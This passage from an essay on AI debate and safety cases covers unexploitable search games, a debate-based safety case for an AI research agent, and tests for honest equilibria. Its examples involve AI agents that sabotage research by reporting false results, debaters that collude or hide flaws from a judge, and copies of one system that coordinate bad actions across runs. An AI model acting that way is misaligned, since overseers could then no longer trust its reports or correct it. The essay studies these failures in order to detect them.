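The same problem affects any task with many correct answers. *Unexploitable search* (2025), a post by UK AISI's alignment team, gives the example of an AI system that offers sound advice about experiments but never mentions what the researchers have overlooked. It proposes another zero-sum game, in which a proposer answers the task and a challenger secretly chooses a property that might indicate a harmful answer. If the proposer's answer has that property, the challenger wins by producing an equally good answer without it. The proposer therefore does best to vary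 its answers unpredictably, so it can't easily serve one hidden aim across many tasks.

The guarantee is weak so far. At equilibrium, at least half of the proposer's answers are harmless if computing power is unlimited and every harmful answer has a harmless alternative that scores about as well. A commenter objected that the game might push a well-behaved system to give harmful answers for the sake of variety. The team replied that harmless answers should greatly outnumber harmful ones, so choosing at random would seldom produce a harmful one. If the challenger shares the proposer's hidden aim, the two might also collude.

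### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. Its example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data center for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a research paper. The developers then reset the data center.

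| Claim | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game | The players collude, or never try a better strategy |
| At any such equilibrium, the system is rarely wrong | Both players compete, but a wrong answer wins |
| The error rate stays low during deployment | The system behaves differently after training |
| The remaining errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome | A few bad actions add up to serious harm |

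For the first claim, developers need to show that realistic models can play the equilibrium strategies, that training has stopped improving the players, and that no much better strategy remains undiscovered. The last part requires exploration guarantees, Buhl and colleagues' term for evidence that the models aren't missing large rewards from strategies they haven't tried. A critic that hides a flaw the judge would recognize misses the reward for pointing it out. An exploration guarantee would therefore be evidence against collusion, without requiring anyone to define or detect a hidden aim.

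Nobody knows how to get such a guarantee. Buhl and colleagues suggest predicting how much reward further exploration would bring, or sampling many answers from a trusted model to see how much reward is available. They expect developers will also need new methods for examining a model's internal workings. The existence of a good equilibrium does not provide this guarantee. Guan and Hou report that their small models settled into degenerate or uninformative play even though the protocol had an honest equilibrium.

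The second claim concerns the quality of the equilibrium. Since developers can't check the answers directly, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process that explores every argument and counterargument and has humans judge every branch. Developers would have to prove that debate reaches nearly the same answers, then argue that these answers are mostly true. The exhaustive process would examine all ten parts of the machine, so a protocol that matched it would avoid that failure.

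The exhaustive process could still be wrong if human judges make systematic errors, or if a debater uses one word in different senses on different branches, since no judge would see both branches. Prover–estimator debate, which the sketch uses as its example, doesn't penalize such inconsistency. A model that stands in for the human judges might also misrepresent them, perhaps in collusion with the debaters.

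To support the third claim, the developers keep training the system while it is in use, through debates about its answers and actions. This makes sense only in a low-stakes setting, which Buhl and colleagues define as one where a few bad decisions can do little damage. The developers then have time to correct the system before the harm adds up.

The fourth claim depends on how bad actions cluster. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in each run, 1% of its actions are bad, and sabotage requires ten bad actions in one run. If the bad actions are independent, a run has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of reaching ten. But an agent could behave perfectly in four runs and take ten bad actions in the fifth, with the same average error rate. Buhl and colleagues reset the data center to make such coordination harder, but they acknowledge that copies of one system might coordinate without communicating.

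The claims in the sketch do not rule out a slanted transcript. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers and note that debate may miss statements that are true but subtly misleading. Debating each action as well as the final paper would catch some of these statements, and the resets limit how far their effects can build up. Overall, Buhl and colleagues consider the argument weak with current techniques.

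### Telling an honest equilibrium from a stable one

Steady win rates, like those late in Kenton and colleagues' training, show only that neither player is still improving relative to the other. Two players that take turns losing would also have steady win rates, as would two whose judge ignores their arguments.

A better test of equilibrium is to freeze the proposer and train a new critic against it. If the new critic wins much more often, the old one was missing something. Buhl and colleagues suggest a version that continues to train the existing critic, but a critic that is hiding flaws might go on hiding them. The new critic should therefore come from a different model, preferably one developers have reason to trust. Even if the new critic can't win more often, the proposer might be giving false answers that no critic can make the judge reject.

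To test for honesty, researchers need questions whose answers they know and have kept out of training. They could plant flaws in the proposer's work and compare what the critic reports in a debate with what it finds when they reward it only for accuracy. Suppose it finds 90 of 100 flaws when working alone but reports only 40 in debates. It can evidently find many of the flaws it leaves out, but it may leave them out because the judge wouldn't believe it. Researchers could check this by having another debater show the judge the same flaws. If the judge accepts them, something else must explain the omissions, such as collusion or a failure to explore.

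Researchers should also disturb the equilibrium. Irving and colleagues point out that a system can be safe either because its debaters have stayed honest throughout training or because debate would correct them if they didn't. Only the second kind can recover from a large change. To find out which kind they have, researchers could replace one debater with a skilled liar and continue training. If the rewards favor honest play, the other debater should expose the lies and the liar should become honest. Kenton and colleagues ran a mild version of this test when they prompted the proposer to hide its mistakes. A stronger version would start from several kinds of dishonesty, including two debaters that already cover for each other.

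A debater that slants a true case could pass all of these tests. To detect the slant, researchers could ask judges about matters that the debate didn't need to settle. After the debate about the bridge, for example, they could ask the judges what caused the damage and compare their answers with those of people who had seen only the verdict. Some difference is normal, because a debate can teach people true things beyond the verdict. But if judges moved toward the same false belief in many debates, that would be evidence of a hidden aim even if every verdict was right.
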